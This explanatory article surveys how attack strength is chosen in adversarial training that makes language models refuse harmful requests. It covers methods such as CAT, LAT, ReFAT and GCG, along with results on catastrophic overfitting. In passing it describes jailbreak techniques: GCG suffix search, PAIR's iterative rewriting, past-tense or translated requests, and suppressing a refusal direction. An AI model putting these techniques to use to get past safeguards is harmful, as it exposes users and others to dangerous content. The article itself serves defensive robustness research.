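# Setting attack strength for each example in adversarial training of language models

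## What does attack strength mean in adversarial training?

Adversarial training prepares a machine-learning model for inputs designed to make it fail. An attack alters some of the training examples so that the current model gets them wrong, and the training step then corrects the model on the altered versions. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s and now also use it on large language models, mostly to make them refuse dangerous requests even when a user words the request to get past the model's safeguards. Whoever runs the training sets the attack strength, which is how much the attack may change an example or how long it may search for a change that makes the model fail.

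Language models usually get refusal training first. A developer trains a working model further on harmful requests paired with refusals, until it refuses such requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the harmful answer anyway. Some jailbreaks are elaborate, such as a long role-play or a string of odd characters found by computer search, but others are very simple. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that putting a request into the past tense or another language can be enough, even against models that have had adversarial training.

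The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked prompts on which the model does what it was trained not to do. ASR depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used test set of harmful requests, found that changing the length of answer they let the model write could shift ASR by up to 30%. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, checked their automatic grader by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" might be false positives. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tests five families of attack on seven models and finds that the ranking of the models changes with the way of measuring success. ASR figures from different papers are therefore poor evidence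 about which training method is better.

### The min-max objective

The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, θ is the model's parameters, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets worse. The attack adds a change δ to the input. A norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of that change, and the perturbation radius ε caps it. The inner loop keeps θ fixed and searches for the allowed δ that raises the loss the most. The outer loop then keeps δ fixed and adjusts θ to lower the average loss over the examples. The attack is then repeated on the updated model.

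If the loss stayed small at the true inner maximum, no permitted change could fool the model. Computing that maximum is NP-hard, as *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, so researchers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD nudges δ in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted region, and repeats this for a set number of attack steps. The attack therefore depends on both the radius of the permitted region and the number of steps spent searching it.

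An image classifier should still label a picture of a cat "cat" when a few pixels change. Past some radius the picture no longer shows a cat, which gives researchers a rough upper limit for ε. For jailbreaks of language models, Hu and colleagues describe the requirement as output safety, meaning that the model should not produce harmful content whatever the prompt. The altered prompt need not keep its original meaning, so the problem itself sets no upper limit on ε.

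The loss changes to match. Each training example now has a harmful prompt x, a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y. The attack picks δ to make the harmful answer more likely, and with that δ in place the model trains on

$$L=\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}$$

The toward loss raises the probability of the refusal, and the away loss lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the pair in a method called R2D2, with a slightly different away term, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. Their term flattens out once p is small, whereas the version above has no floor, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) tried R2D2's term but could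 not get a model that was both robust and useful. They kept the version without a floor and added cut-offs. Hu and colleagues later removed the cut-offs because their models were more robust without them. Most methods also include a third term, computed on ordinary conversations or against the original model's outputs, because a model trained only on the first two can start refusing everything.

Two studies tested whether the toward and away losses improve robustness without an attack. Xhonneux and colleagues ran one of their methods on Google's Gemma model with the attack switched off and saw no gain in robustness. Sheshadri and colleagues got mixed results on Llama 3 8B. Refusal training without an attack cut the success rate of an automated suffix attack from 19.7% to 3.9%, but it raised the success rate of PAIR, a jailbreak in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request,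 from 8.9% to 14.3%. With attacks added to the training, the two rates fell to 0.9% and 3.3%. These experiments compare training with an attack to training without one, so they don't show how strong the attack should be.

### Continuous and discrete attacks

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. It then passes the embeddings through many layers, and the numbers the layers compute are called activations. A discrete attack changes the tokens, while a continuous attack keeps the tokens and shifts the embeddings or activations by small amounts. The result of a continuous attack may not correspond to any text a person could type.

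The best-known discrete attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It adds a suffix to the harmful request and improves the suffix in repeated steps. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to find promising single-token replacements, tries a batch of them, and keeps the best one.

Searching for adversarial prompts takes a lot of compute. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes of a data-centre GPU for one GCG prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model for one R2D2 training example, while their continuous attack takes 10 of each, about 128 times fewer in total. This is the main reason so much work on language models trains against changes no user could make. Researchers hope the resistance carries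 over to real text, and there is some evidence that it does. In a few Gemma models, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under continuous attack and the loss under GCG, though they tested only one base model and one discrete attack.

### What can be turned up or down

Attack strength is really a family of settings.

- The perturbation radius, for continuous attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma at radii from 0.00125 to 0.3. Larger radii went with more robustness and lower scores on a general knowledge test.
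- The number of attack steps. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran GCG for up to 128 rounds on text classifiers that had already had some adversarial training. ASR rose smoothly as the attack got more computation, with no obvious point at which the attack was "finished".
- The number of adversarial tokens, for suffix attacks. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, prove for a simplified model that resisting a suffix of length M takes training suffixes with a length only of the order of √M. In their experiments on five real models, training with 20-token suffixes cut the ASR of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%.
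- The number of attempts. If each try works 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 25 tries succeed at least once about 72% of the time.
- The skill of an attacking model, where one language model writes jailbreaks for another. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Better attackers, judged by a general knowledge and reasoning test, succeeded more often, but success dropped sharply once the target outscored the attacker.

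The evidence suggests that these five kinds of strength are distinct, and that more of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD inside a fixed radius on image classifiers and found that the loss leveled off after a few steps. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images, it kept ending at similar loss values. Once the loss levels off, extra steps add very little, whereas a larger radius allows changes that no number of steps could have reached before. More attempts also don't seem to make up for a lack of skill. Panfilov and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and weak attackers' success still dropped against strong targets. Unlike the other settings, skill is relative to the target, so the same attacker becomes effectively weaker as its target improves.

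The meaning of a step count depends on the training method. Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity, so only the number of steps limits the attack. If every step moves each number by a fixed amount α, as in the attack they build on, then K steps can move it by at most Kα, and the step count limits the attack as a radius would. R2D2 runs only 5 GCG steps at a time, but it keeps returning to the same pool of 180 prompts, so a prompt can accumulate many more than 5 steps before the method replaces it.

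Radii are even harder to compare, because the size of a shift depends on the norm used to measure it. If every number in a 4,096-number embedding shifts by 0.01, the shift has size 0.01 under the ℓ∞ norm, which records the largest single change, but 0.01 × √4096 = 0.64 under the ℓ2 norm, which measures straight-line distance. That same shift of 0.64 may disrupt a model with small embeddings but barely affect one with large embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues account for this by stating each radius as a fraction of the model's average embedding size. They still ended up with different fractions for different models, using 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, 0.075 for Zephyr, and 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2.

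Dividing by size puts perturbations in comparable units but doesn't account for sensitivity, because later layers may amplify a change made in one place and damp an equally large change in another. When Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers of Llama 2 at once, they gave each layer its own ℓ2 limit and chose the limits through trial runs. So a radius from one layer, model or norm is no guide to the right radius for another, and comparing two values of ε is usually not enough to show that one paper trained with "a stronger attack" than another.

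### Fixed, scheduled and per-example strength

Fixed-strength training uses the same radius, number of steps or attacker for every example throughout training. The perturbation δ still varies, because the attack computes a new one for each prompt against the current model. Most of the language-model methods above use fixed strength.

Scheduled strength changes over the course of training by a rule set in advance, alike for all examples. Per-example strength depends on how the current model behaves on each one. Both ideas come from image classifiers, and Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, describe an early case of each. Curriculum Adversarial Training starts with a few PGD steps and adds more once the model copes well with the current attack. Friendly Adversarial Training stops the attack early on each image, near the point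 where the model's answer flips, so an image that fools the model easily gets a mild attack and a stubborn one gets a harsher one. The motive in both cases was that the strongest available attack may be a bad teacher, particularly early on. (The first method shares the abbreviation CAT with the continuous adversarial training of Xhonneux and colleagues, which has a fixed strength.)

The word "adaptive" is more confusing. Security researchers call an attack adaptive when someone has designed it against a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) uses the word this way in its subtitle, "stronger adaptive attacks". Mazeika and colleagues likewise call such attacks vital for judging whether a defence works. "Defence-aware attack" is a clearer name, because these attacks can use the same strength for every prompt, and a training method can set strength per example without using them.

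### Strength and example weight

How strongly an example was attacked is also separate from how much it counts in the training loss, its example weight. The cleanest illustration is WARDEN, a method from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. WARDEN leaves the attack, radius and steps of an existing method alone and replaces the plain average of the losses with

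$$\tau\,\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(L/\tau)\big]$$

plus a term that does not depend on the individual losses. In effect each example gets a weight proportional to exp(L/τ). Suppose two attacked prompts have losses of 1 and 3. At τ = 10 they get about 45% and 55% of the weight, close to a plain average. At τ = 1 the split is 12% to 88%. WARDEN resets τ as training goes on, so it is adaptive in a perfectly good sense, but what adapts is the weight. It even has a setting called ε, which limits how far the weights may stray from equal and has nothing to do with a perturbation radius.

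On Mistral 7B, adding WARDEN to one continuous method reduced the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%. The test used only 40 harmful requests, but it covered four kinds of attack, and a drop that large is unlikely to be noise. The baseline used the same attack at the same fixed strength, so the gain comes from WARDEN's weighting and is not evidence for setting strength per example.

Attack strength is harder to separate from example weighting when a method changes strength per example. A stronger attack on a prompt usually raises its loss, and prompts with higher loss tend to have more influence on the parameter update, even when all losses are averaged equally. A method that attacks some prompts harder may therefore also be giving them more weight. Researchers comparing it with fixed strength have to rule out this reweighting before they can attribute any improvement to attack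 strength.

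## How is a fixed attack strength chosen for language models?

Researchers choose a fixed attack strength mostly by trial and error. They try a few values of the radius and the number of attack steps, keep a combination that leaves the model both robust and useful, and apply it to every example until training ends. Much of the work since 2024 modifies one of two methods published that year, continuous adversarial training (CAT), which attacks the embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT), which attacks activations deeper in the model. WARDEN reweights CAT's losses, DAT (the method of Hu and colleagues) drops CAT's radius and loss thresholds, and LATPC builds on LAT.

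### One training step of CAT

Xhonneux and colleagues used CAT on five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For Mistral 7B, one training step goes like this:

1. Draw 64 examples: 8 harmful requests from HarmBench's training set and 56 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. Each harmful request comes with a harmful answer ŷ and the same refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Turn each harmful request into embeddings and add a shift δ to every token's embedding. Hold the model fixed and adjust δ ten times, moving each number up or down by a small amount α, whichever way makes the harmful answer more likely:

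$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

3. Keep each token's shift inside the radius. For Mistral, its ℓ2 size may not exceed 0.05 times the average size of an embedding.
4. Leave δ in place and compute the toward and away losses, each with a weight of 0.5. Add the ordinary training loss on the 56 conversations, which no attack has touched, with a weight of 1.
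5. Update the model, throw δ away and draw the next 64 examples.

The whole step takes 3.2 seconds on one data-centre GPU, compared with about 26 minutes for a step of R2D2, which searches for real text with GCG.

Even with a fixed radius, longer prompts can shift further in total. The radius ε applies to each token separately, so a prompt of n tokens can shift by up to ε√n, and a 36-token prompt can shift twice as far as a 9-token one.

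It is also not entirely clear which radii the team used. The main text gives 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, but the list of settings in the appendix gives 0.3 for CAT on both models. Anyone who wants to reproduce the method, or compare another one with it at equal strength, has to guess between the two.

### CAT's loss thresholds

In early runs, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the away loss, which has no floor, tended to take over, and models that drove it very low stopped answering harmless requests. They saw similar trouble with the toward loss. CAT therefore has a threshold c for each: 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss (−7.5 for Llama 2). Once a loss L falls below its threshold, CAT replaces it with

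$$0.999\,c + 0.001\,L$$

so that any further improvement has only a thousandth of its former effect on the model. (The formula in the paper has the inequality the other way round, which would damp exactly the examples that still need work. The description in words fits the version here, so this is probably a misprint.)

If the losses are averaged over tokens, as is usual, a toward loss of 0.5 means the model typically gives each token of the refusal a probability of about 61%, and an away loss of −5 means it typically gives each token of the harmful answer a probability of about 0.7%.

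Suppose two attacked requests have toward losses of 2.0 and 0.2. The first still contributes its full gradient to the model's update, while the second contributes almost nothing. The thresholds thus act as a crude per-example control, since a request largely drops out of training once the model refuses it confidently enough. But they change only a request's weight in training, and both requests still get ten attack steps at the same radius. The control is also per-example only if CAT applies the thresholds to each request separately rather than to the batch average, which the formula doesn't specify.

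CAPO, a variant of CAT based on preference training, does without these thresholds. Its loss is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

Here p₀ is the original model, which is given the request without the attack. The quantity h measures how far training has moved the model toward the refusal y and away from the harmful answer ŷ. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, and the loss rises if h moves above or below it. Every example therefore has a stopping point, and CAPO needs no harmless conversations to keep the model from refusing everything.

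On Phi-3-Mini, PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests both before and after CAT, and on none after CAPO. But the CAPO run used a different radius from the CAT run and went through the data 20 times instead of 5, so the new loss may not be the only reason for the improvement.

Xhonneux and colleagues also used CAPO to test the number of attack steps. On Gemma, they replaced the ten small steps with a single step as long as the radius. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points with one step and by 52.5 points with ten. The test set had only 40 requests, so the gap amounts to four requests and is best treated as a tie. The one-step model lost slightly more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (2.5 points against 1.4). One step was therefore enough to resist GCG on this model, but no other attack was tested.

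### One training step of LAT

LAT moves the attack into the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Casper and colleagues had tried an untargeted attack, meant only to spoil the good answer. Sheshadri and colleagues designed the attack to produce a particular bad answer.

Each training step starts with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The attack adds one perturbation at each of layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, only at the positions of the request's tokens. Each perturbation has its own ℓ2 limit. Projected gradient descent adjusts all four together to make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The model then trains on the opposite goal with the perturbations in place.

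To preserve Llama 2's ordinary behaviour, the team alternated this training with fine-tuning on UltraChat conversations. For Llama 3, they instead penalised the model when its predictions on the same conversations differed from the original model's, which generally preserved performance better. Their main version for jailbreaks also includes a CAT-style embedding attack.

The team chose both the radii and the four evenly spaced layers by trial. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) give a more complete set of numbers in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, where they retrained LAT as a baseline for their own defence. They used a radius of 6.0, 16 attack steps with a learning rate of 0.001, and perturbations at the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. They used each round of attack for four model updates.

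LAT's main attraction was that it needed far less computation than R2D2. On Llama 2, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training, while the LAT version needed 9 times as much and did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. Neither comparison varies the strength of LAT's own attack, so the result supports the method but doesn't show that its radius is a good one.

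### How much the settings vary

Other recent papers run LAT with a radius of 2.0 and 8 steps, or a radius of 0.05 and 10 steps. Assogba and colleagues use a radius of 6.0, which is 120 times the smallest of these. The radii may be in different units, and a limit may apply either to each token or to the whole prompt, so this ratio is weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

The right radius also depends on which layer is attacked. In experiments on making models forget dangerous knowledge, Sheshadri and colleagues had to use a smaller radius when they attacked an earlier layer, because otherwise the attack kept the model from learning to forget. They also note that activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a limit that is equal in all directions is somewhat unnatural. When they rescaled the limit to follow this variation, the model forgot less of the dangerous knowledge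 but also lost less of its general ability.

The radius may sometimes not limit the attack. For example, an attack might take 16 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. If each step moves a number by about the learning rate, as in CAT, no number can move by more than about 0.016. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, the ℓ2 shift is then at most 0.016 × 64 ≈ 1.0 per token, so a limit of 6.0 per token would never restrict the attack. If the limit applies to the whole prompt instead, the attack could reach it on prompts of about 35 tokens or more. A reader who sees only "radius 6.0, 16 steps" can't tell which number sets the strength.

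The step counts are easier to compare, at least as a measure of computation, and 8, 10 and 16 steps all require little of it. Researchers seem to agree roughly on how much computation to use for an attack, but not on how large a perturbation to allow.

Many of them also use one setting for several models. Assogba and colleagues describe a single configuration for four models, although layer 24 is almost the end of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and just past the middle of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ran CAT on six models with the radius fixed at 0.05. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older reference model. Mistral 7B fell from 91% to 16% on this measure, while Qwen2.5 7B fell only from 91% to 77%. Mistral also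 ended up more robust than Qwen, with GCG succeeding 7.4% of the time on Mistral and 20.6% on Qwen. A radius of 0.05 was probably too large for Mistral. It may have been a much harsher attack on Mistral than on Qwen, which would explain both results, or Mistral may simply be easier to damage by fine-tuning.

### Attacks that need no search, and mixed attacks

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) has neither a radius nor attack steps. It comes from Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, and builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To find that direction at a given layer, one takes the average activation on harmful prompts and subtracts the average on harmless ones:

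$$r=\operatorname{mean}\big(h(x)\,:\,x\text{ harmful}\big)-\operatorname{mean}\big(h(x)\,:\,x\text{ harmless}\big)$$

where h(x) is the activation at the last token of the request. Yu and colleagues looked at successful jailbreaks of four kinds and found that all of them pushed activations in roughly the opposite direction to r. When the team reset the activations along r to the values that plain harmful requests produce, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. So removing r from a harmful request imitates what a jailbreak does inside the model, and nobody has to search for the jailbreak.

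During training, ReFAT recomputes r every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Half of the time, it subtracts r from the activations of the harmful requests in the last three-quarters of the layers and trains the model to refuse anyway. The training set has 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones, and 150 harmless requests that look dangerous.

The size of the attack depends on the model, because r grows if training pushes harmful and harmless prompts further apart. Every prompt in a batch gets the same r, so the strength isn't set for each example. The researchers choose how often to remove r and from how many layers. They tried four frequencies (25%, 50%, 75% and 100%) and four ranges of layers, with 40 requests as a test set. Removing r half of the time gave the best balance between refusing plain harmful requests and refusing jailbroken ones.

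Yu and colleagues argue that removing r comes close to the worst possible perturbation. Their evidence is that r, taken from the last few layers, did more damage than nearly all of 99 random directions of the same length. This is weak evidence, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely has much effect. A gradient search would probably find a more damaging direction than r.

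The comparison with other methods is more convincing. The table gives attack success rates in per cent and the number of forward and backward passes for each training example.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, PAIR | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, PAIR | Passes (forward / backward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 63.5 | 69.7 | – |
| Refusal training, no attack | 28.3 | 29.1 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 1 / 1 |
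| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | – | – | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT did best against PAIR on both models, with a fraction of the compute, while CAT and LAT were slightly better against GCG on Llama 3. The refusal training row is a proper control because it uses the same data without an attack, and it shows that the attack matters. The other rows differ in too many ways for us to learn anything about attack strength from them. For example, Yu and colleagues tested LAT using the model that Sheshadri's team had released, which was trained on different data. They also report that small changes to the default settings of CAT and R2D2, such as the weight on harmless data, often made the models much worse. The usual settings may therefore be finely tuned to particular models and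 datasets.

MixAT (Dékány et al., 2025) trains on both jailbreak prompts and perturbed embeddings, according to Fu and Wang. Combining them could plausibly help because a continuous attack with a small radius stays close to the original request, whereas a jailbreak in real text can start far from it. But the mixture requires setting two strengths, one for the text and one for the embeddings, and they may interact. Sheshadri and colleagues tried combining R2D2 with LAT but gave up because training became unstable.

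### How long does a training suffix need to be?

For suffix attacks there is some theory to go on. Fu and colleagues derived their square-root rule for a much simpler problem than jailbreaking. A model sees N pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule and has to predict y for a new x. The attacker appends M more pairs and shifts each of their x's by up to ε to spoil the prediction, so each extra pair plays the part of one suffix token. After training against suffixes of length M_train, the model's expected error R under an attack of length M_test satisfies

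$$R\;\le\;O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where d is the number of entries in each x. The proof covers a transformer with one layer and linear attention, which starts from a special initialisation and trains for an unlimited time on an upper bound of the adversarial loss. It also assumes that suffixes are at most of the order of N and that ε is of the order of √d.

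Only the last term depends on the suffixes. Suppose the attacker uses a 100-token suffix and the model was trained on 10-token suffixes. The fraction is then 100² / 10⁴ = 1. If the attacker uses 400 tokens instead, the fraction rises to 16, but training on 20 tokens brings it back to 1. Training suffixes therefore need to be only twice as long to keep the fraction the same when the attacker's suffix is four times as long.

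The theorem describes how fast the training length has to grow, so it doesn't show that 10 tokens are enough against 100. The O-notation leaves out constant factors that nobody knows for a real language model, so the right number could be 3 or 60. The last term is also multiplied by N², so it can be large even when the fraction is 1. The starting point has to come from experiments.

Fu and colleagues also compared fixed strengths in experiments. They trained five models with GCG suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens and attacked each version with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG, the attack success rate rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This fits the theorem but doesn't show that the relationship is a square root, because any formula in which success rises with attack length and falls with training length would also give a positive correlation.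 For some other suffix attacks, the correlation disappeared on certain models, often because the attacks rarely worked after training.

Training on longer suffixes made no clear difference to the success rate of PAIR, an attack that adds no suffix. On Vicuna 7B, PAIR succeeded 84% of the time without adversarial training, 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, 42% after 20 tokens and 55% after 50. With 100 test requests, these rates can easily vary by about five points in either direction, so most of the benefit came with the first 5 tokens. Training on longer suffixes did help the model resist more suffix attacks, but it doubled training time, from 10.2 hours at 5 tokens to 20.4 hours at 50.

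### Does a larger embedding radius help?

Fu and Wang extended this theory to continuous attacks. They gave the simplified transformer an embedding matrix and trained it against perturbations of the embeddings, each within a radius ε. They then tested it against an attacker who changes M of the N raw inputs by up to ρ each. Their bound on the error is

$$R\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

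The σ's are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. The proof uses assumptions like those of the suffix theorem and also requires embeddings to have no more entries than the raw inputs. This last condition is roughly true of real language models, which have tens of thousands of possible tokens and embeddings of a few thousand numbers.

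Since ε appears only in the denominator, a larger training radius lowers the bound. This helps explain how training on impossible inputs can protect against possible ones. How much the bound falls depends on the embedding matrix. If the smallest singular value is 1 and the matrix stays the same, going from ε = 1 to ε = 2 raises the denominator from 2 to 17, while going from 0.05 to 0.1 leaves it almost exactly at 1.

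However, the bound can't be used to decide when to stop increasing ε. With the embedding matrix held fixed, the formula for the trained model's prediction shrinks toward zero for every input as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero is very hard to attack but useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request. The O(1) term is large enough to cover this model's error, so the bound keeps improving while the model gets worse at its task.

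The accompanying experiments don't test the radius, which stays at 0.05 throughout. They test ER-CAT, a version of CAT that adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=\mathcal L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

where σ̄ is the average singular value. The idea is that very large and very small singular values both make the bound worse. On Vicuna 7B, ER-CAT kept the win rate against the reference model at 65%, compared with 37% for CAT, while GCG's success rate was slightly higher (16.4% against 12.6%). On Llama 2 the win rates were about equal and GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6%. On Llama 3.1, though, the win rate dropped from 46% with CAT to 30% with ER-CAT, with little change in robustness.

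CAT and ER-CAT use the same fixed radius, so attack strength doesn't explain the differences between their results. The differences may come from the weight on the adversarial loss rather than from the penalty. Fu and Wang set this weight to 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight could by itself preserve more of a model's usefulness. Changing β from 0.2 to 1.0 also made no consistent difference, which is another reason to doubt that the penalty is responsible. Running plain CAT with a weight of 0.1 would help separate the two effects.

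The evidence on the radius itself comes from the sweep by Xhonneux and colleagues, who trained seven Gemma models with CAPO at different values of ε and β. The main text reports the trade-off already mentioned, in which a larger radius makes the model more robust but less useful. The appendix reports the opposite. As the radius grows from 0.0125 to 0.1, the GCG loss falls from about 14.9 to nearly 0, and the MMLU score rises from 0 to about 0.39. A high GCG loss means that the attack is failing, so on these numbers the smallest radius gave a robust but useless model and the largest gave a useful one with hardly any protection. One of the two accounts must have the direction backwards. The main text is more believable, but a sweep of seven small models with conflicting descriptions is a poor basis for choosing a radius.

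## What goes wrong when the training attack is too weak?

Training against a weak attack can go wrong in several ways. The model may suddenly lose resistance it had gained. The attack may stop fooling the model, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Or the model may learn to resist the training attack but still be fooled by stronger ones. Researchers have studied the sudden loss most closely, though nearly all the evidence for it comes from image classifiers.

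### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD is slow because it takes many steps for every training example. A much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes only one:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

FGSM changes every pixel by the full radius, in whichever direction raises the loss at the original image. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used FGSM to train classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with a radius of 8/255, or 8 out of 255 brightness levels. They then tested the classifiers with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

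| Where the training attack starts | Step size | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| A random point within the radius | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| A random point within the radius | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| A random point within the radius | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Training with seven-step PGD gave 50.7% on the same test but took 69 minutes. Training with one step from a random starting point gave most of the benefit in 12 minutes.

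The models that ended at 0% robust accuracy had resisted PGD reasonably well partway through training. Then, within a couple of passes through the data, they lost all of that resistance while still doing well against FGSM. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. When they tried step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255, robustness rose with step size up to about 10/255, but step sizes above 11/255 gave 0% robust accuracy.

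A larger step makes the training attack worse, probably because it produces less varied changes. The attack clips each pixel's change to the radius of 8/255, so with a step of 16/255 every pixel ends up exactly 8/255 above or below its original value, wherever the attack started, and the model never trains on a smaller change. With a step of 10/255, a pixel changes by the full 8/255 only about 63% of the time and by less otherwise. Both failed runs in the table trained only on changes of the full 8/255.

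A single step finds the worst case only if the loss keeps rising from the original image to the edge of the permitted region. Let t be the fraction of that distance, and suppose the loss is 4t(1 − t). The loss rises at t = 0, so FGSM steps to t = 1, where the loss is back to 0. PGD with steps of a quarter of the distance would stop at t = 1/2, where the loss is 1. The model then trains on the FGSM image, which it already gets right, and nothing in the training lowers the loss in between. This would explain why models rarely recover by themselves.

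Measurements on collapsed models are consistent with this. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) attacked a model trained on FGSM at 8/255 and found that its accuracy dropped sharply for changes of 2/255 but stayed high for changes of 6/255. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) likewise found that small FGSM changes fooled a collapsed model more effectively than large ones. In that paper, training with unclipped changes, which are more varied, raised robust accuracy from 43.6% to 47.6% and did not collapse at radii up to 11/255.

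But the bend in the loss can't fully explain the collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained on a different one-step attack, based on a method called DeepFool, and saw a different kind of collapse. Large changes still did more damage than small ones, but the attack produced smaller and smaller changes until they no longer fooled the model. Modifying the training images can also cause the collapse, as Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) showed in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*. They describe its mechanisms as still poorly understood. Individual images also differ in how much they contribute to the collapse. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), models trained on images with large loss gradients collapsed at smaller step sizes than models trained on images with small gradients, which is one reason to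 set the step size separately for each image.

The simplest remedy is to take more attack steps, but this loses the computation saved by using a weaker attack. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) note in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that strong random noise prevents the collapse at smaller radii without extra computation. At larger radii, researchers also need a penalty that keeps the loss nearly linear around each image.

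Robust overfitting is a different problem from catastrophic overfitting, and it occurs even with a strong training attack such as PGD. The model keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images, but its resistance on new images slowly declines, so the best version of the model comes some time before training ends. Catastrophic overfitting is sudden and affects the training images as well. In one 200-epoch run by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (an epoch is one pass through the data), it happened around epoch 13. They describe it as overfitting to the weak attack rather than to the training set. Stopping early helps with both problems, but a stronger training attack remedies only catastrophic overfitting.

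### Is there a similar collapse in language models?

No one seems to have clearly demonstrated catastrophic overfitting in a language model. The few experiments that come close to testing for it showed no collapse, but none was designed to look for one.

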